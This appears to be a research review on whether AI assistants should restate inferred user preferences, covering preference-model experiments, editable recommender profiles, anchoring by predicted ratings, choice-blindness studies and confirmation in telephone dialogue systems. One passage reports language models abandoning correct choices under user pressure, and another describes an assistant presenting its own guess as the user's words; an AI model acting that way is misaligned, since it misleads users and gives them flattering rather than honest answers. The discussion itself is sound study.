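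In multicriteria decision analysis exercises, patients rate how much each consideration matters and a model calculates how well each treatment fits their ratings. For example, a patient who cares a lot about a quick recovery and little about repeat visits might learn that radiotherapy fits better than surgery. Witteman and colleagues found that these exercises led to choices that fit patients' values better than other kinds of exercises did. This suggests that telling people what their values imply helps. The evidence is tentative because results varied widely between trials in some pooled analyses and the reviewers had to sort quite different methods into broad categories.

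Congruence is also an awkward measure for these exercises. A patient who fills in the ratings carelessly, reads that radiotherapy fits those ratings, and picks it for that reason still counts as a success. The trials therefore show that people act more consistently with what they said, but it is harder to test whether they said what they really wanted.

Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, tested a program that inferred people's priorities from their reactions to examples, which is closer to an assistant's restatement. The 282 participants, who had a history of cancer other than lung cancer, imagined that they had early-stage lung cancer and could choose between surgery and a precise form of radiotherapy. One group compared 12 pairs of hypothetical treatments. The program then showed them which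 features, such as side effects or certainty of success, their answers suggested were most important to them, but not which treatment fitted those priorities. Another group ranked six features themselves, and a control group did no exercise before choosing.

People who read the program's inferences made more congruent choices than the control group, but they did not report being clearer about their values or feeling less conflicted. The researchers added the congruence measure after collecting the data, and they used a different standard for each group. They compared the first group's choices with the program's estimates, and the control group's choices with rankings that people made after choosing. That makes it hard to say how much of the difference is real. Participants also had no chance to correct the program, so the experiment tests only the effect of reading an inference.

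### Turning choices into sentences

An assistant that has only seen someone's choices can't tell which of the many differences between the options mattered, a problem that patients' ratings avoid. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that small classes influenced the choice and alphabetical order didn't, but a standard preference model treats every difference as an equally plausible reason. Their method, published in July 2026, gives the model a short list of sensible reasons, in words that users can read and correct.

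They tested it on moral dilemmas and films. The list for each comes from a mostly automatic process:

1. The researchers draw 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. A language model suggests five reasons why someone might prefer each option in a pair. It has to word them generally, as in "Drawn to slow-building atmospheric tension", so that they could apply to other pairs.
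3. The model merges these reasons into about 50 themes and condenses the themes into ten dimensions, each with a name and a description of its low and high ends. The film dimensions include humor intensity, emotional depth and family-friendly content. Those for dilemmas include privacy, moral integrity and financial prudence.
4. For each dimension, the model judges which of two options has more of the quality. It judges each pair twice, with the order reversed, and the researchers keep only the consistent verdicts. From these they calculate a score for every option.
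5. A separate model represents each option as a list of 4,096 numbers. A regression finds the combination of those numbers that best reproduces the scores, which links the named dimension to the data that the preference model learns from.

The ten dimensions cover only about 15% of the variation between options, but they predicted people's choices at least as well as the ten dimensions that capture the most variation, which have no readable names. Putting the model into words therefore reduced accuracy little, if at all, in these two domains.

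### Turning corrections into a prior

The preference model has a weight θ for each dimension. When someone chooses between two options, u is the difference between the options on that dimension, and

probability of choosing the first = σ(θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θ₁₀u₁₀).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A total of 0 gives 50%, a total of 1 gives 73% and a total of 2 gives 88%.

After each choice, participants in two of the three groups saw three sentences about themselves, one for each of the three dimensions on which the options differed most. The sentences about films used five levels: "prefer to skip", "aren't into", "are indifferent to", "like" and "love". The level depended only on the choice just made. Someone who picked a much more violent film over a quiet one might see "You love action intensity", even if they had picked it for the lead actor. These guesses were crude,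 so participants had plenty of reason to correct them.

One group could confirm or remove each sentence. The other group could move each sentence to any of the five levels. The model's guess was already selected, so a participant in a hurry could submit it without reading the sentence.

The researchers then converted the answers into a prior, a starting estimate of each weight that the choices can override. Each level has a numerical value, and a removed sentence counts as zero. For dimension k, the prior is

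θ̄ₖ = (sum of the values the person endorsed) ÷ (number of times dimension k appeared).

Suppose the five levels are worth −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and over three choices a participant reads that they love action, then that they like it, then that they love it. If they affirm the first sentence and remove the other two, the prior is (2 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.67. A participant who can choose levels can also change a guessed liking to a dislike. They might keep the first sentence, change the second to "are indifferent to" and change the third to "aren't into", which gives (2 + 0 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33.

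Finally, the researchers scale the prior so that its overall size matches that of the weights estimated from choices alone, and look for the weights that minimise

−Σ log(probability of each choice the person made) + (λ/2)·‖θ‖² + (μ/2)·‖θ − θ̄‖².

The sum is small when the weights make the person's actual choices likely. The λ term, based on the squares of the weights, keeps the weights from growing too large when there is little evidence. The μ term penalizes weights that differ from what the person said about themselves. If μ is zero, the feedback has no effect, and if μ is very large, the choices have little effect.

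### Accuracy and approval

The researchers recruited 450 people for the dilemmas and 449 for the films through Prolific, an online research panel. After five practice rounds, each person made 20 choices, answering "Which action is more ethical or understandable?" for dilemmas and "Which movie would you rather watch right now?" for films. The researchers measured accuracy by predicting each choice from the others.

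In the group that saw no sentences, the named dimensions alone improved accuracy by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films, compared with a model that used ten random directions. No correction from users added as much. An assistant could get this larger benefit by thinking about people's choices in sensible terms, without telling them anything.

For the other two groups, the researchers fitted each person's choices with and without the feedback. The table shows the resulting gain in accuracy, in percentage points, and how strongly participants preferred the summary of their preferences that used their feedback, on a six-point scale. Positive scores favour that summary.

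| | Gain with tuned settings | Gain with launch settings | Preference for the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, choose a level | +2.3 | +1.1* | +0.64 |
| Films, affirm or remove | −0.7* | +0.1* | +1.07 |
| Films, choose a level | +2.6 | +0.5* | +1.37 |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The tuned settings, including λ and μ, are those that worked best for other participants. The researchers fixed the launch settings before collecting the data, and those settings gave the feedback too much weight. A designer starting in a new domain without a pilot study might get results closer to the launch figures. Wojtowicz and colleagues recommend a pilot of about 50 people to choose μ.

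Even the best result, a gain of 4.5 points, is modest. It means predicting about one more choice in 20 correctly, and participants had to judge 60 sentences to achieve it. The model that used feedback was well ahead when there were only a few choices to learn from, but the two models converged as choices accumulated. This agrees with the simple rule for checking, since a guess based on two or three choices is more likely to be wrong. It also suggests that an assistant should restate its guesses to new users and do so less often as it learns more about them.

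It isn't clear why affirming and removing worked better on dilemmas while choosing a level worked better on films. Choosing a level lets people answer more exactly, which should have helped in both cases.

The most important finding for assistants is that people's approval was not a reliable sign of accuracy. In the film group that could affirm or remove sentences, people clearly preferred the summary built from the inferences they had affirmed, although the feedback did not help predict their choices. The mismatch is larger than the tuned figures suggest, because participants judged summaries produced with the launch settings, under which neither film group had a detectable gain in accuracy. Both film groups still liked the summaries more than the dilemma groups did. Every group that gave feedback also rated the predictions based on it as more accurate, although each person rated only one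 prediction from each model.

Participants may have preferred these summaries because they recognised what they had just said. Someone who has affirmed "You love humor intensity" several times will probably like a profile that puts humor at the top. Or the summaries may have described people's general tastes correctly, while their choices of what to watch "right now" depended on their mood. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Either way, a developer who judged restatements by how much users liked them would have counted the film results as a success without learning much about whether the assistant could now choose a better film.

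Wojtowicz and colleagues also ran the procedure with simulated participants, each of whom had fixed preferences on two or three dimensions and made a mistake on about one sentence in ten. With the launch settings, the simulated feedback improved accuracy by 3.7 and 5.7 points in the two dilemma conditions and by 1.2 points in both film conditions. Real people's feedback improved accuracy by less than half as much in all four conditions. The researchers suggest that real people may systematically overstate or understate some preferences, which the simulation's random mistakes don't reproduce.

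No group saw deliberately false inferences, so the experiments can't show how often people would notice one. The paper also doesn't specify whether the feedback on a held-out choice was held out too. If it wasn't, it would have leaked some information about the answer, because the sentences came from the choice itself.

The restatements may also have influenced the choices used to test them. Participants read three sentences about themselves after the first choice and then made 19 more. Someone who has just read "You love action intensity" might lean towards the action film next time, much as seeing a rating can pull a person's own rating towards it. The feedback would then predict later choices partly because it helped cause them. Comparing two models of the same person's choices can't reveal this effect, because both models learn from choices made after the person read the sentences.

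### Profiles that people can edit

Some recommender systems now let people correct inferences like these in everyday use. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind Instagram's Your Algorithm feature, which lists a user's inferred interests in plain language. A language model proposes interests from recent activity, and the system discards those with too little support in the user's own history. Users can add or remove interests, and their edits override later inferences until they change them again.

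Meta asked 393 real users to review 7,261 of the interests on display, and they rated about 88.5% as accurate. That figure includes any wrong guesses that users accepted, so the true share of correct guesses could be lower. In 41% of rejections, users had watched the content without being interested in it, and in another 29% the interest had been temporary. In most of these cases the system seems to have identified what people watched but misinterpreted it, as with the traveller whose employer capped the nightly rate. Users can correct such mistakes in seconds, whereas more viewing data might not fix them.

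A correction is useful only if the system acts on it, and Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) used simulated edits in *SteerEval* to test whether it does. They took real people's film ratings, had a language model write a profile of each person, and added a sentence asking for more or less of a topic. The 94 topics ranged from genres to content warnings such as "the dog dies". For each edit, they measured how often a film relevant to the topic ranked above an irrelevant one. Asking for more of a topic raised this rate by 4.8 percentage points on average, and asking for less lowered it by 2.7.

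Genres moved about three to four times as far as content warnings. A request to avoid films in which the dog dies had almost no effect, probably because the model often lacked information about which films those were. When Zhou and colleagues added that information to the film descriptions, the average effects rose to 13 and 17 points. They also tried a faster ranking method that compares the text of the profile with each film description. With that method, asking for less of a topic produced more of it, apparently because any mention of the topic made the profile more similar to descriptions of films about it.

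Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, got a still weaker response from a system that predicts film ratings from a written profile. They changed a profile from romantic comedies to crime thrillers and scored 330 films before and after. The predicted ratings rose by about the same amount for romance, action and crime, so the rankings barely changed. The share of crime films in the top 50 went from 28% to 30%. A user who corrected their profile in this way could therefore have received much the same recommendations. The researchers attribute the weak response to the system's training, which taught it to predict how highly people rate films they have already chosen, but little about which films they would choose.

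When Instagram users edit their interests, what they see changes. On average, 79.6% of the new interests users declared produced a matching video later the same day. Guo and colleagues randomly assigned some users to versions of the system without components that act on these additions, and removing all of those components lowered same-day matches by 33.5 percentage points. In a separate randomised test, demoting content similar to an interest users had removed made such content 11.8% less likely to reappear that day than under the existing filter.

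It is less certain whether users were better off. People who had declared interests liked 11.55% of the recommendations that matched one and 9.90% of the others. But they skipped slightly more of the matching videos within three seconds and spent 10% less time on each. As with the film summaries, people's behaviour didn't match their approval. These last figures compare different videos and don't come from a randomised test, so the matching videos may simply have been shorter.

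## Experiments on whether a stated guess changes the answer

Someone who reads "You love action intensity" and then picks the action film may have already wanted it, or the guess may have influenced the choice. To find out which, researchers have to show some people deliberately wrong guesses and compare their answers with those of people who saw an accurate guess or none. Researchers who study recommender systems have been doing this with predicted ratings for more than 20 years.

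Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, asked members of MovieLens, a film-recommendation site run by a University of Minnesota research group, to rate films again with a predicted rating in view. The researchers had altered some of the predictions. Members tended to rate towards the prediction they saw, whether or not it was accurate. Their ratings stayed fairly consistent when the researchers changed the rating scale, so they weren't inventing their opinions. They could also detect a system that manipulated its predictions, so apparently a group of users can recognise that a system is unreliable and still lean towards the ratings it shows.

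### Ratings given straight after viewing

A member who barely remembers a film has some reason to consult the prediction. In three laboratory experiments, Adomavicius, Bockstedt, Curley and Zhang removed that reason by collecting ratings as soon as people had seen what they were rating. Their paper was for the *RecSys 2011 Workshop on Human Decision Making in Recommender Systems*, edited by Felfernig, Chen and Mandl (2011).

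In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. Most of them also read that a recommender system predicted they would give it either 1.5 or 4.5 stars, a number the researchers had assigned at random. Some viewers read this before the episode and others afterwards. Two further groups read that the system was in early development and that its prediction was tentative. The average ratings were as follows.

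| When viewers read the prediction | Prediction of 1.5 | Prediction of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before the episode, described as tentative | 2.83 | 3.08 |

Viewers who saw no prediction rated the episode 3.22. Showing a prediction after the episode had about the same effect as showing it before, so it can't have worked mainly by changing how viewers experienced the episode. The researchers think the prediction acts as an anchor while people are forming an answer. An assistant that asks "You care most about price, is that right?" also shows its guess while the user is forming an answer.

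When the prediction was called tentative, the gap between the two groups was 0.25 stars instead of 0.70, and the researchers could not distinguish the smaller gap from zero. This is weak evidence that an assistant can avoid the problem by adding "I may be wrong, but". Each group had only about 30 people, and the paper gives no direct test of whether the two gaps differ. Going by the reported means and spreads, chance alone would produce a difference that large between the gaps about one time in five.

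The second experiment used a real recommender, which predicted how each of 197 people would rate a programme they had never seen. Before watching, people read the true prediction, the prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, or no prediction. On average, people who read the raised prediction rated the programme 0.40 stars above the true prediction, and those who read the lowered one rated it 0.12 stars below. A three-star difference between the predictions shown therefore produced a difference of about half a star in the ratings.

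The average difference was 0.13 with an accurate prediction and 0.14 with none, so accurate predictions seem to have done no harm. However, the average could also stay the same if accurate predictions lowered enthusiastic viewers' ratings and raised lukewarm viewers' ratings, which would make the ratings less spread out. The standard deviations showed no sign of this, at 0.96 with an accurate prediction and 0.94 with none, but groups of about 50 are too small to reveal a modest effect.

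For the third experiment, 61 people rated 50 jokes, so that the system could learn their taste, and then 40 more with a predicted rating beside each. Ten of the predictions were genuine. The researchers moved the other 30 up or down by half a star, one star or one and a half. On average,

rating given ≈ rating without the error + 0.35 × (error in the displayed prediction).

The relationship between prediction errors and ratings was roughly linear, so small errors had an effect too, and people are presumably least likely to notice those. The effect also makes the system look more accurate than it is. If ratings move 35% of the way towards a wrong prediction, a prediction that is one star out will look only 0.65 stars out when the developer compares it with the user's rating. The effect varied widely between people. The correlation between a person's ratings and the errors they saw averaged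 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so a few people ignored the predictions or even moved slightly away from them.

The journal version of these experiments, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), describes the displayed rating as an anchor for a preference the viewer is constructing. It also concludes that the effect depends on how reliable the system seems, and so can't come only from having a number in mind.

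### Attempts to remove the bias

*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) tested an algorithm for correcting ratings afterwards without changing the display. It judged the approach "very problematic", most likely because anchoring differs so much between people and items. The wide range among the joke raters is consistent with this. An assistant's developers would have the same difficulty correcting a log of users' replies, because there is no standard amount of agreement to subtract.

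The alternative is to prevent the bias when people give their ratings. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019) compared several ways of displaying a recommendation and found that graphical displays reduced the bias more than numbers did, although none removed it. Scale compatibility explains part of the bias, because a prediction in stars is easy to copy when people have to answer in stars. A restatement such as "You care most about price" contains no number, so it should avoid that part of the bias, but the researchers found that scale compatibility was not the only cause.

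A personal prediction doesn't seem to bias people more than an average of other people's ratings. Adomavicius and Zhang compared messages such as "we think you'd rate this product 4.5/5" with average ratings from other customers, and found that both biased people's later ratings to a similar degree. This is mildly reassuring about restatements, since they are always personal.

### Choices people never made

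A predicted rating is openly the system's opinion, whereas researchers on choice blindness tell people something false about what they themselves have just chosen. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed people pairs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. They then showed participants the chosen face and asked them to explain their choice, but in 3 of the 15 rounds they used a card trick to show the rejected face instead. Sauerland (2014), in *This is the person you selected*, reports that participants in this experiment missed 308 of 354 swaps (87%). People in such experiments also tend to give reasons for the choice they didn't make.

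Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, used a similar trick to switch people's preferred jams and teas. Even with flavors as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, people noticed the switch no more than half the time. In *Haptic choice blindness* (2013), participants handled real objects and were about three times as likely to notice a swap when the objects were distinctive as when they were similar.

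*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested moral opinions, which might be expected to be firmer than tastes in faces or jam. The researchers stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, such as whether protecting citizens' integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. The rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as government surveillance of email. When participants turned back to the first page, a lightly glued slip stayed behind on the clipboard and exposed reversed versions of some statements. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have agreed that it should be allowed to.

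The participants read three of their answers aloud, two of which the trick had reversed. The experimenter then summed up each position by asking, "so you do agree that [statement]?" For the reversed answers, this meant asking people to explicitly confirm a view they had rejected minutes before. Participants had no time limit, and the experimenters had promised not to judge or argue. Yet 69% of people accepted at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original view.

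People with stronger opinions on a statement were more likely to notice a reversal, but they still missed 31% of reversals when their original answer was at either end of the scale. People who described their moral opinions as strong in general did no better than others. Politically active participants noticed reversals more often when the statement concerned a current issue than when it was a general principle, which suggests that having thought about the specific question helps more than having firm convictions.

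In the most recent of these experiments, reported in *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu asked 50 people to pick the better AI response in each of 20 pairs. After some choices, a new page displayed the selected response and asked for a justification. Four times per person, the page instead displayed the rejected response under a heading that labeled it as the one they had selected. The other response was no longer visible, so participants had to rely on memory. Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four swaps. One picked an explanation of why Lucifer is known as the morning star, then was shown a response that calls Lucifer a planet and praised it as "specific and accurate".

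For each experiment that reports an exact or approximate rate, the table shows the share of swaps or reversals that people noticed at the time. It also includes *Self-delivered misinformation*, in which researchers moved people's marks on a questionnaire by an average of more than half the scale's length and then discussed the answers with them.

| What the researchers changed | Noticed at the time | Source |
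|---|---|---|
| The better of two AI responses | 9% | *Aligning to Illusions* |
| The more attractive of two faces | 13% | Johansson and colleagues |
| The preferred object, from a similar pair | about 22% | *Haptic choice blindness* |
| A moral principle | 34% | Hall and colleagues |
| A current moral issue | 49% | Hall and colleagues |
| Answers on a questionnaire | 61% | *Self-delivered misinformation* |
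| The preferred object, from a distinctive pair | 70% | *Haptic choice blindness* |

### Doubts that people don't voice

Some of the participants who said nothing about a swap weren't fooled by it. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote in their justification that the response wasn't the one they had selected, so criticising the response didn't count. By a looser standard, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation. Nine of them described it in a questionnaire afterwards, though they hadn't objected to any of their four swaps. Some justifications also fitted the original response better than the swapped one, as if the participant remembered the real choice without realising it.

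*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found something similar in Argentina. People were less confident in the altered answers than in the unaltered ones, even when they didn't notice the alteration. An assistant that waits only for a yes or no would miss that doubt and record the guess as confirmed.

A missed swap can also affect what people choose next. Wu cites earlier studies in which false feedback about faces affected later choices and reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, also report that earlier studies found people liked the swapped-in option more within seconds. But Rieznik and colleagues looked for changes in voting intentions and found none, contrary to the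 Swedish result. Selection is also a problem, because people who miss a swap probably had little preference between the options to begin with, and some of them would have changed their minds anyway. A fair comparison needs unswapped pairs in which people's preferences were just as close.

If many later preferences do shift, a wrong guess in an assistant's memory does more harm than a single bad booking. A user who mistakenly confirms that price comes first may then book cheaper hotels, and the assistant would treat those bookings as further evidence that it was right.

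Wu also tried swaps on 15 language models. After a model had chosen a response and explained its choice, Wu calmly congratulated it on choosing the other one. Nine of the models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. But when Wu described the choice correctly and urged the model to reconsider, the median model switched 91% of the time. Some models relied on rereading their own explanation to spot a swap. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 1.5% of swaps with its reasoning in the conversation and 52% without it. Developers often use models to stand in for people, but these results, though from older models, differ enough from the human ones to make a language model a poor guide to how often people would correct a wrong restatement. People would miss more quiet mistakes than a model that can reread its own preferences, and may be better at resisting pressure to change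 their answer.

### Summaries and questions that steer

Evidence about written text is more useful here than evidence about star ratings, because a restatement is also text. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, September 2026) reports an experiment on the AI-written summaries that Amazon places above its customer reviews. The researchers asked 278 people to imagine buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Each person read the product description, then either an AI summary or four customer reviews, then the other, and rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The researchers rewrote the real summaries so that each had a positive and a negative version covering the same features.

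The researchers estimated that a summary shifted attitudes in the expected direction by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and by about 0.4 when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. The estimates also imply that a negative summary shown first lowered attitudes by about 1.5 points, while a positive one raised them by only 0.3. Some of that difference may be an artefact, because people had just read a description written to sell the product and may have had little room to become more enthusiastic.

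The late summary had less influence, which is another reason for an assistant to follow SHELF's order and ask an open question before giving its guess. But Wang and colleagues' participants had read four reviews before they saw the late summary, while a user who has only answered a question has no new evidence to weigh against the guess.

People were not good at telling what had influenced them. They ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summary about 84% of the time, including about 28% of all cases in which the summary had actually influenced them more. They made the opposite mistake in only about 5% of cases. Helpfulness isn't quite the same as influence, since a reader could reasonably find a summary persuasive and the reviews more useful. Still, if users tell a developer that a restatement didn't sway them, that is weak evidence that it didn't.

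The study used extreme summaries of products that nobody was going to buy, and it did not involve the participants' own tastes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests something closer to a statement about what someone values. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI systems on people's choices between two behaviours. The researchers taught participants the scoring rules of a simple driving game, in which a vehicle earns points mainly for reaching its destination and loses one for every move. Participants then compared two short stretches of driving and picked the better one.

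There are at least two sensible ways to judge a stretch of driving. One is to count the points scored so far, which favours a vehicle that has picked up coins on the way. Another is to measure how far the driver has fallen short of the best possible play, which favours a vehicle that is heading efficiently for the destination. In one experiment, 39 people saw the points for each stretch, 43 saw the shortfall, and 42 saw neither. Nobody told the first two groups to use these figures, but their choices fitted the figure they saw better than the third group's choices did. In another experiment, the researchers changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to wordings that encouraged one criterion or the other. The effects were smaller and less consistent, and were statistically significant for only some combinations of criterion and game.

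The researchers had a benign purpose, to get people to answer in the way that a training algorithm assumes they do. Everyone had the same goal, a high score, and the experiment didn't change it. Drawing people's attention to one consideration was still enough to change their choices. A restatement such as "You care most about price" might work in the same way, leading users to focus on prices even if their feelings about money and location haven't changed.

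### How much of this applies to assistants

None of these experiments tests what happens when an assistant openly tells someone what it has concluded about them. In the rating studies, people saw a number they could copy. The swaps misled people about their own behaviour, using a page or clipboard they had no reason to distrust, whereas a restatement is presented as someone else's inference. People probably find it easier to disagree with "It looks as though you care most about price" than with what seems to be their own handwriting.

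That distinction is lost if the assistant doesn't keep track of where its beliefs came from. For example, it might infer in May that price comes first, store that without marking it as a guess, and tell the user in September, "You said price matters most to you," when the user never said so. This resembles the clipboard trick, but the four-month gap makes it harder for the user to remember the truth. OpenAI's rule that its models should keep what a user said separate from what the model inferred therefore stops an assistant from giving its guess the authority of the user's own words, as well as keeping the records tidy.

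Critics of choice blindness experiments often object that participants hardly cared about their choices. The objection is fair to Wu's experiment, in which people were paid to judge strangers' questions and agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, little better than chance. It is less fair to the moral survey, where people missed reversals of opinions they had placed at the end of the scale. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* tested the objection directly. Adolescents noticed 11.1% of swaps at the time when the choice was relevant to themselves and 9.5% when it wasn't, though with only 87 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Children choosing toys in the same study noticed more than half of the swaps, so what people are choosing between seems to matter more than whether the choice concerns them.

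Whether a user notices a wrong guess seems to depend more on how different it is from the truth and how much the user has already thought about the matter, as the results for objects and for politically active people suggest. The traveller with the feather allergy will almost certainly object to "You're happy with any kind of pillow". The traveller still deciding about a river view would find a wrong guess hard to tell from the truth, so a detection rate well below half would not be surprising.

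The difference matters for the choice between restating and asking. In the Lisbon example, with a 90% chance that the guess is right, restating beats booking silently if users catch more than about 8% of wrong guesses, but it beats an open question only if they catch more than about 37%. Some of the rates in the table are above 37% and others are below it, so the experiments don't justify a general rule. They do show that the detection rate for restatements is the figure most worth measuring. They also suggest that this rate will vary so much between kinds of preference that a single average would mislead.

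There is hardly any evidence on the other quantity in that calculation, the share of right guesses that become wrong when restated. In the television experiment, accurate predictions did not change average ratings, which suggests that the share is low. But nobody in these studies read an unflattering truth about themselves, such as that they always book the cheapest room.

### When following the guess is learning

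A shift towards the guess, so far counted as a distortion, is sometimes a sensible response to information. A guess based on a traveller's last six bookings and the reviews they left afterwards may reflect tastes they have forgotten or never noticed.

Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues make the best case for this in *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (2022). They ran a six-month field experiment on MovieLens with more than 1,000 users. For each user, they took the 750 films the site would have recommended most strongly and randomly divided them into three groups. The site recommended films from the first group, with a predicted rating. For films in the second group, it only asked users in regular surveys what they expected the films to be like. It told users nothing about films in the third group.

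People watched 1.2% of the films in the untouched group, about 1.4% of those they had only been asked about, and about 3.0% of those the site recommended. Asking about a film without giving a prediction, which is much like asking an open question, had little influence on what people watched, while recommending it with a prediction had much more.

The surveys suggest why. When users were very unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and brought their expectations closer to the site's prediction. Users who already had a firm view had little room to change it. Recommendations also led users to look up more films, raising the share whose details page they opened by 4.5 percentage points, from 1.2% in the untouched group. These results are what we would expect if users treated the predictions as evidence from a site that has no films to sell. The surveys may understate the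 change, because they couldn't measure expectations about films that a recommendation had already persuaded people to watch.

People who are unsure are the most open to anchoring, so a larger shift among uncertain users doesn't show whether they were anchored or reasonably treated the guess as evidence. A shift towards a false number doesn't show this either. The viewers who read that a recommender expected them to give a comedy 4.5 stars didn't know that the number was random, so if they trusted the recommender, they could have reasoned soundly and still been misled.

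A better question is whether people give the guess as much weight as it deserves. Suppose a person's own impression of a joke and the system's prediction are both imperfect measures of how much they like it, with unrelated errors. The best estimate is then an average of the two, in which the prediction gets a weight of

w = a² ÷ (a² + b²),

where a is the typical error in the person's impression and b is the typical error in the prediction. The joke raters behaved as if w were 0.35. When they saw no prediction, their ratings differed from the system's predictions with a standard deviation of 1.07 stars, which combines both errors. For a weight of 0.35 to be right, a would have to be about 0.6 stars and b about 0.9. People would have to be wrong by more than half a star, typically, about how much they liked a joke they had just read. That seems like a lot, although it isn't impossible on a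 scale marked in half stars.

The same formula gives a more favorable result for restatements made before a decision. Someone choosing between a river view and €30 hasn't stayed in either room, so a is large, and a guess based on years of bookings may deserve a lot of weight. It deserves much less if those bookings reflect an employer's price cap, but the user can allow for that only if the assistant says what its guess is based on. A statement such as "Your last six hotels all cost under €80" lets the user check the evidence behind the conclusion "You care most about price."

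Two kinds of evidence would help separate learning from anchoring. First, people who are learning should change their answers more for a source with a good record than for one with a poor record, and hardly at all for a number they know to be random. The experiment with the tentative prediction weakly supports this. The second kind has to be gathered later, when the guess is no longer visible. If the Lisbon traveller has learned something from "You care most about price", they should be happier with the hotel than similar travellers who answered an open question, and the same preference should predict the hotel they pick in September with no restatement on the screen. A lasting preference isn't enough to show learning, because people sometimes go on preferring a face they never chose. The traveller also has to end up better off when the guess was right, and a traveller who received a wrong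 guess has to be able to stop being influenced by it.

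## Experiments on the form of the check

The wording and timing of a check may also affect whether users catch a wrong guess. Designers of telephone speech systems had to work on this long before language-model assistants existed, because their software often misheard callers, who had no screen showing what it had recorded. *Miscommunication and error handling*, a thesis chapter on spoken dialogue, explains that a system that can't make out a caller's words can ask for them again, but if it settles on the wrong words, the mistake may go unnoticed until much later or forever. Telling callers what the system heard gives them a chance to object.

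According to the chapter, the strength of the check should depend on how uncertain the listener is, how serious a misunderstanding would be and how much effort the check takes. The cost-benefit rule for assistants uses the same three factors.

### Checking a caller's destination

At the end of the 1990s, Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, in *Problem Spotting in Human-Machine Interaction*, studied two Dutch systems that gave train times over the telephone. A system that has recognised the caller's destination as Swalmen can confirm it explicitly, by asking "Do you want to go to Swalmen?", or implicitly, by asking "When do you want to travel to Swalmen?" The implicit check saves a turn if the destination is right, but if it is wrong, the caller has to correct the assumption in the question instead of answering it.

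Twenty people made three enquiries with each system, for a total of 120 calls. One system used only explicit confirmation, and the other used mostly implicit confirmation. The table compares callers' replies when the system had everything right with their replies when it had misheard something or wrongly assumed something, such as that they wanted to travel that day.

| Callers' replies | Explicit, right | Explicit, wrong | Implicit, right | Implicit, wrong |
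|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of words | 1.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| Contained "no" | 0% | 57% | 0% | 15% |
| Corrected something | 0% | 73% | 0% | 92% |
| Silence | 0% | 3% | 3% | 10% |

Callers had to do the most work after a wrong implicit check, since a plain "no" doesn't answer a question about when they want to travel. The figures for those checks come from only 29 exchanges. The two systems also differed in voice and in how much they said, so the form of the check may not explain the whole difference.

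A system that listened only for "no" after an explicit check would have missed 43% of the problems. Treating anything other than a yes as a warning would have caught 94% of them, and 88% of the warnings would have been genuine. An assistant that asks "You care most about price, is that right?" could likewise treat "I suppose so, usually" as a warning. In *Belief Updating in Spoken Language Interfaces*, Bohus used data to estimate how much each kind of response should change a system's confidence in what it had heard. In a user study with a deployed speech system, this made conversations more efficient and more often successful.

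Krahmer and colleagues excluded 44 exchanges, including those in which callers had accepted a wrong result, so the exact detection rate is unknown. Since 145 wrong checks remained in the analysis, callers missed at most about 23% of all wrong checks, even if every excluded exchange was a missed error. Callers noticed errors more often than people did in the choice blindness experiments, presumably because callers know their own destination.

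### Corrections and annoyance

*Characterizing and Predicting Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts) analysed 152 calls that 39 students made to TOOT, an American telephone system for train times. Callers made an average of 1.3 corrections per task when TOOT confirmed explicitly, 4.6 when it confirmed implicitly and 7.1 when it didn't confirm at all. Explicit confirmation took slightly more turns than implicit confirmation (13.4 against 11.7), but callers rated their satisfaction at 31 out of 40 with explicit confirmation, 24 with implicit and 22 with none. *Corrections in spoken dialogue systems* (Swerts, Litman and Hirschberg, 2000), an earlier analysis of the same system, also found that users preferred a longer conversation with fewer errors to correct.

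This comparison probably makes explicit confirmation look better than it is. The version of TOOT that used it also kept control of the conversation and asked only specific questions, whose possible answers are fewer and easier to recognise. The other versions gave callers more freedom, so TOOT had more chances to mishear them.

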